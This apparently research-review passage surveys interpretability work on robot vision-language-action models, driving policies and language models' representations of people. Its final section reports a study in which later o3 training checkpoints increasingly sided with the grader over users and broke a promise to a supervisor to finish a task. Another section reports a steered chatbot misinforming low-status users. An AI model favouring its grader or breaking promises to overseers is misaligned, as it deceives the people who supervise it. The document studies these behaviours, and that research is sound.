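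The test should therefore measure the first command at the new angle, before any error can show what correction is needed. Training has to include both loads and cables. With loads alone, a policy could learn to scale every correction by sin θ, and its stored correction would then amount to an estimate of the mass. A probe can make the same comparison by trying to distinguish loads from cables while the arm is level and both require the same torque. It would perform at chance if the memory held only the correction.

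The walking and robot-hand results rule out only the simplest version of the correction account. No extra force can restore movement to a locked knee, so LocoFormer must have changed how it moved its other legs. It could still have found a workable gait by reacting to each stumble, without storing which knee had locked. A better test would be to let the policy adapt while walking forwards, then command it to turn or walk backwards for the first time since the fault. A policy with a lasting body model should protect the damaged leg from the first step, whereas one that had only adjusted its forward gait would have to adapt again.

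### Marking a body as one's own

Even a lasting body model would not amount to a self-model. In all these experiments the agent controls one body, and that body's sensors feed the same inputs throughout. The network can treat a jammed joint like any other obstacle, without representing the joint as its own. The blind agents' collision detection includes one component of agency, because it compares the movement an action should produce with the movement that follows. But an agent can make that comparison without having to tell its own body from another.

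Researchers could make a policy need to identify its own arm by showing it two identical arms on camera and withholding its joint sensors. One arm would follow the policy's commands while the other replayed a recording, and the two would swap roles without warning. The most informative moments would be when both arms have the same posture and speed, because only the memory of past commands and movements then shows which arm is the policy's own. A feature that marks ownership should switch soon after each swap, and steering it should make the policy correct its movements based on the wrong arm. The question matters in practice for vision-language-action models, which often have their own arm in view, and for robots that share a workspace with others of the same design.

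## Feature analysis of large robot models

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large robot policies built on pretrained vision and language models. They contain features that track the gripper during a task, and changing some of these features changes how the arm moves. Most of them look more like parts of a movement, or records of familiar scenes, than like a representation of the robot's body. No published study appears to have tested whether VLAs have features that represent nearby people.

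### From camera images to motor commands

A VLA receives camera images, a written instruction and often proprioceptive readings, such as the position of the arm and how far the gripper is open. It converts these inputs into tokens, each a list of numbers. A transformer then updates each token's hidden state layer by layer, passing information between tokens. Developers train the model mainly by behaviour cloning on recorded demonstrations. Most of the studies here use demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, or DROID, a large collection recorded with real robot arms in many places.

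OpenVLA, which has 7 billion weights, outputs actions the way a language model outputs words. It picks one of 256 values for each of seven numbers, which set the gripper's movement, rotation and opening. π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has about 3 billion weights and splits the work between two 18-layer networks, a vision-language backbone that processes the inputs and an action expert that takes the backbone's hidden states as input. The expert uses a method called flow matching to refine random numbers into a sequence of 50 actions over ten passes.

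Methods for interpreting language models don't transfer automatically to these designs. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* lists seven properties the methods rely on, including a single stream of hidden states, one pass through the network per output, and a target word to check the output against. A VLA lacks between two and six of these, depending on its design. The usual tools still give plausible numbers, but the numbers no longer mean the same thing. π0.5, for example, has two streams of hidden states and takes ten passes to produce its actions. It also has no target word, so researchers have to run the robot to find out what a change to the model does.

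### Training a sparse autoencoder on a robot model

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a hidden state h from a few active features z. The original objective, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, keeps z sparse with a penalty on total feature activity, but recent work on VLAs instead sets a fixed limit on the number of active features:

z = TopK(W_enc h),  ĥ = W_dec z,  loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + αL_aux

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in the hidden state. When features stop activating, the extra term L_aux trains them to reconstruct whatever the active features missed.

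In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders of this kind on eight layers of π0.5. For the backbone, they averaged the hidden states of all tokens at each timestep into a vector of 2,048 numbers and learned up to 2,048 features, with at most 100 active at once. Larger feature sets left many more features permanently inactive, although autoencoders for language models usually have far more features than inputs. The most active features in an example episode reappeared when they repeated the training from different random starting points.

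An autoencoder can reconstruct hidden states accurately and still lose information the policy needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced hidden states with their reconstructions as a simulated robot performed tasks. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction explained 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. They attribute this to OpenVLA's use of 256 discrete action values, because a small reconstruction error can change which value is selected, and these mistakes accumulate. With the same kind of replacement, π0.5 still succeeded at least 95% of the time at every layer they tested.

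Averaging over tokens can do similar damage. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found that replacing the hidden states of π0.5's 50 action tokens with a reconstruction of their average cut success from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the autoencoder explained over 95% of the variance. The features that Swann and colleagues found in averaged hidden states may therefore miss details that the policy needs to act. Researchers can limit the damage during interventions by adding only the effect of the edit:

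h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z)

where z′ is the edited list of features. Everything the autoencoder failed to capture then stays in place.

### What a probe can read about the arm

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fitted linear probes to four VLAs: OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. Each probe took a layer's average hidden state as input, and the reported scores come from the best layer on a held-out tenth of the data. R² ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 for the gripper's position and from 0.53 to 0.99 for its orientation. The probes predicted the gripper's opening nearly perfectly, but were less accurate for the next movement command, especially in real-world data.

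A high probe score for the arm's position shows very little when the model receives that position as an input, as π0.5 does. OpenVLA is more informative because it receives one camera image and no body readings, so it must get the arm's position from the image. But the arm is usually in plain view, and a probe might be able to read its position from a pretrained vision network before any training on robots. Probing the same network before that training would show how much the robot demonstrations added. Buurmeijer and colleagues compared the four models with one another but not with this baseline.

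The models are also difficult to compare. In an earlier workshop abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues described action-related features as poorly separable in OpenVLA but accurately recoverable in π0.5. But their full paper reports readable information in both designs, and a larger gap between simulated and real data than between the designs. They also tested OpenVLA on a different dataset from the other models, so any remaining difference could come from the data.

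### Features for grasping and carrying

Swann and colleagues looked for features without deciding in advance what the features should represent. They inspected a random sample of 120 features from π0.5 and OpenVLA and judged 95 to be interpretable, meaning that the feature's activity consistently coincided with a recognisable event or scene.

Some of the clearest features came from layer 5 of π0.5's backbone and were active in more than 99% of LIBERO episodes. One became active when the gripper was above the object it was about to grasp. Another became active at each grasp and each placement, so twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. A third was active while the robot carried an object and grew stronger as the gripper approached the goal. In the DROID version of the model, a feature responded to pinching thin objects such as plate edges and sugar packets, and was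 about half as active for wider grips on cans and blocks.

The pinching feature could represent how far the gripper is open, which is a state of the robot's body, or it could represent how thin the object in view is. Closing the empty gripper to the same width would help distinguish the two.

Swann and colleagues then steered two of the LIBERO features in three simulated tasks each. When they turned up the feature for being above an object, the robot hovered over the object and didn't pick it up. When they turned up the carrying feature, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the goal, in one case pushing a basket out of the way.

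The hovering suggests that the first feature sets the target of the gripper's movement, rather than only representing where the gripper is. If it only represented position, the policy should have lowered and closed the gripper as if it were already in place. The carrying result is more ambiguous. The robot would head for the goal if its network wrongly represented an object in the gripper, but also if the network had entered the carrying phase of its routine. Researchers could test this by making the object slip out halfway. A feature for holding an object should become less active once the cameras show the loss, while a feature for the carrying phase might stay active until the arm reaches the goal.

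These steering results are more illustrations than measurements, because the main experiments include no success rates and no comparison with random directions. Swann and colleagues also found that many features with a clear meaning had little or unpredictable effect on behaviour. They ran their experiments only in simulation, but Grant and colleagues describe a later version in which features also influenced which object a real robot chose.

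### How many features are memorised

Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across varied episodes, and memorised if it is tied to a particular episode, scene or narrow version of a task. They labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset, leaving out ambiguous ones, and fitted a classifier to sort the rest. For LIBERO the classifier is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89n + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

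c is the share of episodes in which the feature is active at least once. The other quantities are averages over those episodes: n is the number of times the feature switches on, a is its peak activity, and r is the length of each burst as a fraction of the episode. σ turns the sum into a probability, so a sum of zero gives 50%.

| Model and data | Features classified | General | Share memorised |
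|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 backbone, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5 backbone, DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO's Goal tasks | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

They conclude that larger and more varied training data produce more general features. This is plausible, but the DROID classifier has different weights, so the two percentages for π0.5 don't measure quite the same thing.

The LIBERO formula also penalises features that mark a single moment. If a feature switches on exactly once in every episode, when the robot finishes the task, then n and c both equal 1 and the first three terms add up to −0.51. The classifier will call that feature memorised unless its average peak is about 1 or higher. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that features active only at the start or end of many different episodes don't fit their two categories, so the true number of general features may be higher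 than the number in the table.

The label "memorised" describes when a feature is active, not what the policy uses it for. A feature that responds to only one kitchen could help the model recognise that kitchen without storing any sequence of movements. Such features could be common, since LIBERO's 40 tasks take place in only about 20 visual settings. Steering memorised features sometimes made the robot move in a particular direction and sometimes seemed to make it repeat a learned sequence, so at least some of these features may be linked to stored behaviour.

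### Changing speed, height and grasp

A different method relies on the words that a VLA learned before it controlled a robot. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied the feed-forward part of each transformer layer, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

The activity of neuron i, fᵢ(x), depends on the input x, but its vector wᵢ is the same for every input. The researchers identified the words in the model's vocabulary that each vector favoured. They then picked groups of neurons associated with words such as "slow" or "up" and held their activity at a chosen value while the model ran. Identifying the words requires a matrix that translates hidden states into words, which the *Hitchhiker's Guide* lists as a convenience. The models they steered, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, still have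 this matrix because they output actions as tokens.

In simulation with OpenVLA, activating "fast" neurons moved the gripper 27.7% further on average than activating "slow" ones, across ten tasks run ten times each. Standardised effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so in at least one comparison the "slow" neurons apparently moved the gripper slightly further.

Häon and colleagues also used a physical UR5 arm, with π0-FAST fine-tuned on 75 demonstrations of carrying a toy penguin at different heights. Over ten runs per condition, steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, while steering the "high" neurons or random neurons made little difference. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction worked less well than steering. In a similar test of speed, the robot executed only the unsteered model's actions, while the researchers recorded what the steered versions would have done.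 Steering the "slow" neurons produced the smallest proposed movements, but the test didn't show whether the robot could complete the task at the slower speed.

Buurmeijer and colleagues steered with their probes instead, making the smallest change to the model's activations that brought a probe's prediction into a desired range. On a real arm, the unsteered π0.5 picked up a coffee mug by its handle in 14% of 50 runs, and otherwise gripped the rim with a finger in the coffee. Steering raised this to 74%, compared with 46% for a reworded instruction and 38% for Häon and colleagues' method. In another task, the robot chose a banana over a metal fork for a blender in 52% of runs without steering and 100% with it. The baselines did not include random directions. These probes predict what the robot is about to do, so the results are evidence that steering can control the robot's choice of action,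 not that the model represents the robot's body.

Jin and colleagues chose features by when their activity changes. They simplified the gripper's path into straight segments, treated the points where segments meet as key moments, and sorted similar moments into groups, such as grasps and releases. They then ranked features by how sharply their activity rose, fell or spiked at those moments, and set the top few to zero one at a time.

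| Where the feature was removed | Drop in success, event-related features | Drop in success, random active features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 19.2 points | None |
| π0.5 backbone, four layers | 0.7–2.7 points | 0.3–1.0 points |
| π0.5 action expert, four layers | 81.2–96.4 points | 0.7–23.4 points |

In OpenVLA, removing the event-related features also did much more damage than removing features chosen for being highly active, which lowered success by less than 5 points. In the action expert, however, removing highly active features of any kind stopped the robot from succeeding, so the large drops there are not evidence that event-related features have a special role. In both OpenVLA and the expert, features picked for one task mattered about as much in other tasks from the same group, so they are unlikely to be records of single episodes.

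Milder changes show more about what a feature does. Multiplying one feature in the action expert by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher in one task, and scaling a different feature added 7.2 cm in another. All 50 trials succeeded. The first feature came from the random sample used as a control, so finding it did not require the ranking by events. On a real robot told to approach either red or yellow packets of chips, scaling features changed how close the gripper came to the correct packets but did not reliably control which colour it approached.

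### Replaying one task in another scene

Grant and colleagues replaced much larger parts of the network's activity. They recorded the hidden states of π0.5's action expert during a successful run of one task, then gave the model a different scene and task. At every timestep, they overwrote the expert's hidden states in layers 16 and 17, for all 50 action tokens, with the recorded ones. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the arm's actions were more similar to those of the old task than to those of the new one. When they used random vectors of the same size instead, this happened about half the time, as expected by chance.

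The researchers conclude that the model stores motor programs tied to absolute positions in the workspace. But the expert's layers are numbered from 0 to 17, so overwriting the output of layer 17, the last layer, makes the model compute its actions almost entirely from the recording, apart from the random numbers with which flow matching starts. The old trajectory would therefore return even if the policy normally tracked every object perfectly. The random control rules out general disruption as the cause, but it doesn't address this problem.

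Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a UR10e arm, recorded its hidden states during one task, and injected them during another. One task used a plush toy and the other used blocks. The arm performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, and never did so without the injection. They then moved the recorded task's object by 10–15 cm. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials with the injection, although the unmodified policy went to the new one. The policy could therefore use the object's visible position when its hidden states were unaltered.

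Moving objects without altering the network gives better evidence of memorised positions. Grant and colleagues describe a simulated robot that put a can of soup in a basket as instructed, but dropped the can off the table when they moved the basket 5 cm. They also cite a benchmark in which success rates fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0, and to at most 38% for π0.5, when objects were moved slightly. These failures suggest that the models rely heavily on where objects were in training, although poor visual estimates of the new positions could also explain them.

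The old task returned less often in other models, at 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower rate to the way its layers alternate between visual information and action planning. But their intervention on SmolVLA overwrote only part of what each layer passes on, which may partly explain the lower rate. Within SmolVLA, injecting into the action expert brought back the old task three times as often as injecting into the vision-language part. Injecting into the expert sent the arm to wrong places, while injecting into the vision-language part tended to make it stall. This fits their view that the vision-language part selects the goal and the expert produces the movement.

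The study also shows that a policy may barely use information that a probe can read from it. Probes identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every model that takes instructions. Yet OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous actions, succeeded at LIBERO's object tasks 96% of the time without an instruction and 100% of the time with the right one. In an early workshop abstract, Grant and colleagues had described language as "read but not used". The full study shows that this depends on the task. When several goals were possible in the same scene, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded only 12% of the time without an instruction.

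### Body, motor routine or remembered episode

A feature that is active while the gripper is high above the table could represent the gripper's height, the carrying phase of a routine, or a familiar scene in which the gripper is usually high. In ordinary demonstrations all three occur together. Grant and colleagues point out a similar problem with objects, whose identity always goes with their position in training. Researchers could separate the explanations by varying one thing at a time and then steering the same feature:

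| What the feature represents | Same arm posture, different phase of the task | Same posture and phase, unfamiliar scene | Feature turned up while the gripper is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the gripper | Activity stays the same | Activity stays the same | Arm moves lower to compensate |
| Carrying phase | Activity changes | Activity stays the same | Arm rises or heads for the goal |
| Remembered episode | Activity may change | Activity disappears | Arm heads for a place from that episode |

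The most useful result of this test is the direction in which steering moves the arm. If the policy uses the feature to estimate the gripper's height, exaggerating that height should make it aim too low, whereas if the feature is part of a command to lift, the arm should rise. Jin and colleagues' features for lifting a bowl behaved like commands, as did the "low" neurons on the UR5. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that pushing along a probe's direction for vertical movement had a graded effect on the commanded movement, but they didn't report the same experiment with the probe for the gripper's height. That would be a simple next step, ideally in OpenVLA, which has no separate height reading to correct the error.

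None of these experiments tests for a lasting model of the body, because each fine-tuned model controlled only one type of arm.

### Human hands and bystanders

The closest work on human hands studies a video model that does not control anything. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (2026) describes features that respond when a hand approaches or manipulates an object in first-person video. One was active in five clips in which a hand moved an object or changed its grip on it. Only five clips were inspected for each feature, so it is unclear whether these features respond specifically to human hands or to any object that moves another.

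A VLA's backbone has probably learned to recognise hands from its pretraining on images and text. Behaviour cloning trains the model to use that information only if demonstrators reacted to people, for example by slowing down when someone reached across the table. If nobody appears in the demonstrations, a feature for hands could be easy to decode but have no effect on the robot's arm.

The missing test would record a VLA's hidden states while a person's hand, a second robot's gripper or a plain object of similar size moves along the same path through the workspace. A feature for human hands should respond to the person's hand in unfamiliar scenes, whether the hand is moving or still, and much less to the other two. Researchers would then remove the feature and check whether the arm comes closer to hands while still avoiding other obstacles. A similar test for a bystander feature could compare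 a person with a moving cart of similar size beside the robot. These experiments should start in simulation, because Jin and colleagues warn that badly tuned changes can cause large, sudden movements of a real arm.

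## Representations of people in driving models and language-model agents

Driving models and chatbots deal with people constantly, so tracking people is more useful to them than to a robot arm trained at an empty table. Probes can read a road user's speed from a driving network, and a character's mistaken belief or a user's age from a language model. Steering some of these features changes what the model forecasts or writes. There is less evidence that the features guide actions. Erasing a pedestrian from the camera image hardly changed the planned paths of six driving policies.

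### Networks that forecast road users

Some self-driving systems use one network to forecast where each road user will go and other software to drive. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) studied three such forecasters: Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR. These transformers take a road user's recent positions, orientation, speed and acceleration, along with a map and the surrounding traffic, and output six possible future paths.

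Linear probes could read the road user's speed, acceleration, direction and type from the hidden states. On Waymo data, the speed probe for RedMotion chose the correct one of four classes 94.5% of the time. That accuracy means little on its own because the input already contains the speed.

Taş and Wagner steered a model's forecasts by changing its hidden states. They took the differences between hidden states with opposite properties, such as low and high speed, and found the main direction along which those differences varied. Adding the speed direction to the hidden states raised or lowered the forecast speed almost in proportion to the amount added. They also altered the data so that road users moved at about half their recorded speed after the forecast began. On this data, steering calibrated to halve the forecast speed cut the average distance between the true path and the best of the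 six forecasts by 64%.

Taş and Wagner built a direction from pedestrian to vehicle in the same way, but it is only 10.9° from the direction for speed, so pushing a forecast towards "pedestrian" mostly pushes it towards "slow". They expected this, since vehicles usually move faster than people on foot. The probe for type may rely on something other than speed, but the steering direction isn't evidence of a separate feature for people. Finding one would require comparing pedestrians with vehicles that move at walking pace.

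### Policies that drive

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, examined two driving policies, one trained by behaviour cloning from recorded human driving and the other by reinforcement learning in a simulator. Linear probes predicted which of 64 squares around the car a nearby vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later.

For both policies, the probes did better on the hidden state than on the raw input. The reinforcement-learning policy had no human actions to copy, so reward alone can apparently make other vehicles' movements easier to decode. That policy also received only one timestep of input, so it must have rearranged information already in that input, as the networks in the three-landmark game did.

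The cloned policy's advantage over the raw input grew with training data up to about 10,000 scenes, then levelled off. The gains were largest in easy cases, such as vehicles driving straight ahead. In near-collisions, the policies often failed to predict the other vehicle's movement in time. They also drove worse when the researchers removed other vehicles at random, even though an emptier road should be easier. This suggests that they probably relied partly on irrelevant cars.

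The researchers then edited the hidden state to correct a wrong prediction about another vehicle. The policy's plan for its own car, as decoded by a second probe, shifted towards a safer path. This connects information about another driver to planning, but not yet to action. Counting collisions while the edited policy drives would test whether the edit also makes its driving safer.

None of those probes concerned pedestrians. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how six released driving policies respond to pedestrians, without examining the networks' activity. Each policy outputs a path for the next few seconds. The researchers erased one pedestrian from a real camera image, filled in the background and compared the new path with the original. An independent object detector found the pedestrian in every original image but in only 8.5% of the edited ones.

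The test used 246 scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's route. The car was standing still in most of them, so the test also included runs of every scene with the speed input set to 4 and 8 metres per second. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian in view came within a metre of where the pedestrian went. Restoring the pedestrian produced avoidance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%), counting a path as avoidance if it moved by at least half a metre on average and gained at least half a metre of clearance.

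The first requirement is modest. A car that brakes gently from the start, at 1 metre per second squared, falls an average of about a metre behind its original plan over the 2.5 seconds compared. For all six policies, darkening the image to resemble night moved the plans further on average than erasing the pedestrian did, although darkening shouldn't change the correct path.

A speed input that doesn't match the scene could confuse a policy, but the avoidance rate was the same at the recorded speeds, at one case in 53. A more serious limitation is that the policies planned from recorded frames and never drove, so they had no chance to brake later.

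| Networks | Output | Evidence about other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer, RedMotion, HPTR | Forecasts only | Speed is readable and steerable |
| Cloned and reinforcement-learning policies studied by Jeon and colleagues | Driving actions | Other vehicles' future positions are readable, and correcting them changes the decoded plan |
| Six policies tested by Yang and colleagues | A path for the car to follow | Erasing a pedestrian rarely changes the path in the expected way |

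The six policies may still have a feature for pedestrians. Probing their hidden states on the original and edited images would show whether each network fails to represent the pedestrian or represents the pedestrian but barely uses the information.

### A character's belief and the truth

Language models first learn to predict text, much of which describes what people want, know and wrongly believe. Psychologists tell children stories in which something changes while a character isn't looking, to test whether the children understand mistaken beliefs. Researchers now test language models with similar stories.

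In one story from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024), a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers followed each story with a statement, in this case about what the pitcher contains. They fitted two linear probes to each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model. One probe predicted whether the statement was true, and the other predicted whether the story's main character would believe it.

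The first probe worked on many attention heads. The second was at chance on most heads but exceeded 80% accuracy on a group in the middle layers. Zhu and colleagues describe the first probe's output as the model's own belief. It is more cautious to call it the truth within the story, because the test does not separate what the model believes from what the story states.

They then steered the most informative heads in Mistral and a second model, DeepSeek-7B, while the models answered questions about characters' beliefs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the character's belief was true, when it was false, and in both versions of the same story.

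| Direction added | Mistral: true | Mistral: false | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true | DeepSeek: false | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| "The character believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| "The character believes this, but it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The direction for the character's belief had almost no effect, another case in which a probe detects a property but its direction doesn't control behaviour. The combined direction, from a single probe for both properties, greatly improved Mistral's answers. It mainly made DeepSeek more likely to treat characters as mistaken, which improved its answers about false beliefs but worsened those about true beliefs, so the share of stories with both answers right barely changed.

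The combined direction is also ambiguous. A statement can be believed but false only in a story where someone's belief differs from reality, so the direction could represent any mismatch between a record and the current state of the world.

### Mistaken beliefs, old photographs and Python lists

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested that possibility by comparing beliefs with records that involve no mind. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on one street and leaves before it moves to another. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. The third version is a short Python program. After `b = a.copy()`, the list `b` keeps its old values when `a` changes, but after `b = a`, `b` changes too.

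The researchers patched the output of one attention head at a time from one prompt into another and measured how far the answer shifted. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, heads in layers 29–35 had most of the effect when the prompts differed in whether the belief was out of date, while heads in later layers had most of it when only the correct answer differed. Across all 1,920 heads, the pattern of effects for outdated beliefs correlated at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.87 with the pattern for code.

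They then steered 22 of the earlier heads along the average difference in activity between outdated and up-to-date cases. On questions about beliefs, the direction from photographs shifted the difference between the two answers' scores by 23.2 more than a random direction did. The direction from beliefs shifted it by 20.9, and the one from code by 15.6. Assigning the same directions to the wrong heads had almost no effect.

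The heads therefore seem to signal that a record is out of date, whether or not the record is someone's belief. The overlap is only partial in reverse, since on questions about code, the direction from beliefs had 36% of the effect of code's own direction. Sahin and colleagues note that the models may also have mechanisms specific to beliefs.

This matters for monitoring how an agent represents its user. A coding agent constantly handles old copies of files, so a monitor based on these heads might respond to those as well as to a user's mistake. Stories in which two characters hold different beliefs about the same object would be a harder test, because the model would need more than a single signal for "out of date". It would also have to track which character holds which belief.

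### Watching agents in a grid world

Stories often say whether a character saw a change, but a policy in a game has to infer this from what it observes. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to that situation with 1,296 short videos, each with a text description, of two agents moving between three rooms on a 10×7 grid. A closed door blocks an agent's view. Models that accept both images and text had to answer questions about what an agent believed.

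GPT-4o was right in every case where the agent's belief was false but in only 6.2% of cases where the belief was true. It seems to have answered as if the agent had always missed the change, even when the door was open. A high score on one kind of question could therefore be misleading, so the useful score is the share of matched pairs with both answers right. GPT-4o scored 6.2% on this measure and people scored 99.8%, while guessing independently between two options would give 25%.

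The researchers probed the attention heads of two smaller models, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL. Many heads from the middle layers onward separated correct from incorrect accounts of an agent's belief. Steering the best heads raised the share of pairs with both answers correct from 23.6% to 31.2% for Qwen2-VL and from 0.8% to 22.0% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video.

Despite the large second increase, the final score is still below what independent guesses would give. Before steering, the model almost always gave the same answer to both versions of a scene, which guarantees one mistake per pair. Steering made its answers vary more, and only some of that variation matched what the agent had seen. The main results also lack a comparison with random directions.

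These models observe the grid world but don't act in it. If one of them controlled an agent there, researchers could test whether the same heads affect the agent's moves, such as whether it goes to open a door when its partner is looking in the wrong room.

### What a negotiator wants

Negotiation requires a model to use what it infers about another person. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly states that its partner wants firewood, then offers water when told only to continue the negotiation. The researchers looked in the internal activity of two language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for representations of both negotiators' beliefs, desires and intentions.

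The method uses two copies of the same model. The first processes a dialogue in which two people negotiate how to divide food, water and firewood. The method then copies the first model's activity at one layer into the second, which answers a question such as how much each person wants each item. With activity from layer 2 of Llama-3, the second copy identified the first negotiator's desires 40.8% of the time. That fell to 8.4% with layer 15 and 2.4% with layer 24.

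The researchers conclude that models encode mental states mainly in their early layers, but there is a simpler explanation for the scores. Early layers have only begun to transform the words, so their activity gives the second copy something close to the dialogue itself, which it can interpret with its own layers. This would explain why layer 2 scores almost the same as the base model's 39.8%. Late layers may score low only because the second copy cannot use activity in that form. Classifiers fitted directly to each layer also did well on the early ones. This is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion, though a classifier may need only the words that negotiators use to say what they want.

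The team then trained the early layers of the first copy until the second answered more accurately, and used the pair to write the next line of each dialogue. On a scale from 0 to 1, human judges' average rating of how well Llama-3's replies reflected mental states rose from 0.165 to 0.485, compared with 0.310 for fine-tuning across all layers. The rating for negotiation strategy rose less, from 0.460 to 0.595.

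Better information about the other side can therefore improve what a model says in a negotiation. But the training changed how the network computes, so this result doesn't show that the original model used its inferences. The judges also rated single replies, and a fuller test would measure the deals the model reaches.

In *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues compare the activity of two interacting models and report that it becomes synchronised. The degree of synchrony reflected how engaged the models were and correlated strongly with their social performance. To check whether shared input causes the synchrony, researchers could add a third model that reads the conversation without taking part. If its activity were equally synchronised, shared input would be enough to explain the result.

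### What a chatbot infers about its user

Features that describe the user are the most likely to affect a real person. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for features describing the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had no suitable conversations with real people, so they used 13,900 conversations written by language models playing users who varied in these attributes.

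The best linear probes were 94–98% accurate on held-out conversations. They read the chatbot's internal activity at the end of an added sentence in which it began to state the user's age or other attribute. These attributes were probably easier to detect than they would be in real conversations, because the instructions required each conversation to reflect the user's assigned attribute. GPT-4 could identify the assigned age, gender or status from the text alone in 88–95% of cases. The probes could be much less accurate with real users.

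To steer the chatbot, Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the end of the user's last message, just before the chatbot answers. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and got two replies to each by steering the model in opposite directions. GPT-4 then had to match the replies to the two kinds of user, and guessing would be right half the time. It matched them correctly for 93–100% of the questions, depending on the attribute. The original probes were slightly more accurate at reading the attributes, but steering with them led to correct matches for only 80–93% of the questions.

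This design has a built-in control, because steering that merely disrupted the model wouldn't make each reply suit the intended kind of user. The effects of steering could also be harmful. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers steered its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights.

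The experiment is the clearest example here of a feature about a person changing how a model treats that person, but it involves only a single written reply. An agent that books the trip could act on the same feature without showing the user which options it had left out.

### Learning from text and learning from reward

All the language models in these probing studies had gone through post-training, the stage after text prediction in which developers train a model to follow instructions. None of the studies compared a model before and after that stage, so they don't show which stage produced the features. Sahin and colleagues say their design doesn't answer this question.

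Language-model agents plausibly learn to represent people through text prediction. A character's next action in a story depends on what the character believes, just as a cook's next move in a recorded kitchen game may depend on the partner's skill. A model that predicts the text well has to keep such information. Training the model to act could then strengthen the features that help earn reward, or add new ones. Researchers could separate these effects by running the same probes and interventions on a model after text prediction, after instruction training and at several points during reinforcement learning.

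In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used a behavioural comparison to study whether OpenAI's model o3 would side with its users and developers or with its grader, the automated process that scores its work during training. They examined four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

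Normally all of them want the same thing, so the researchers trained the model to believe that they want different things. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents in which, for example, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents had to describe both preferences, because a model that serves its users might otherwise assume that they share the grader's preference.

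If R is the share of answers in a given style, the model's tendency to side with the grader is

Δ = logit R(grader wants it, users don't) − logit R(users want it, grader doesn't)

where logit R is the natural logarithm of R / (1 − R). The result is zero if swapping the preferences makes no difference, and positive if the model follows the grader.

This gap grew during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties, and changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. These results are averages over three features of coding style and 14 sets of tasks. So the later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

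The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then couldn't finish the work without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
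|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

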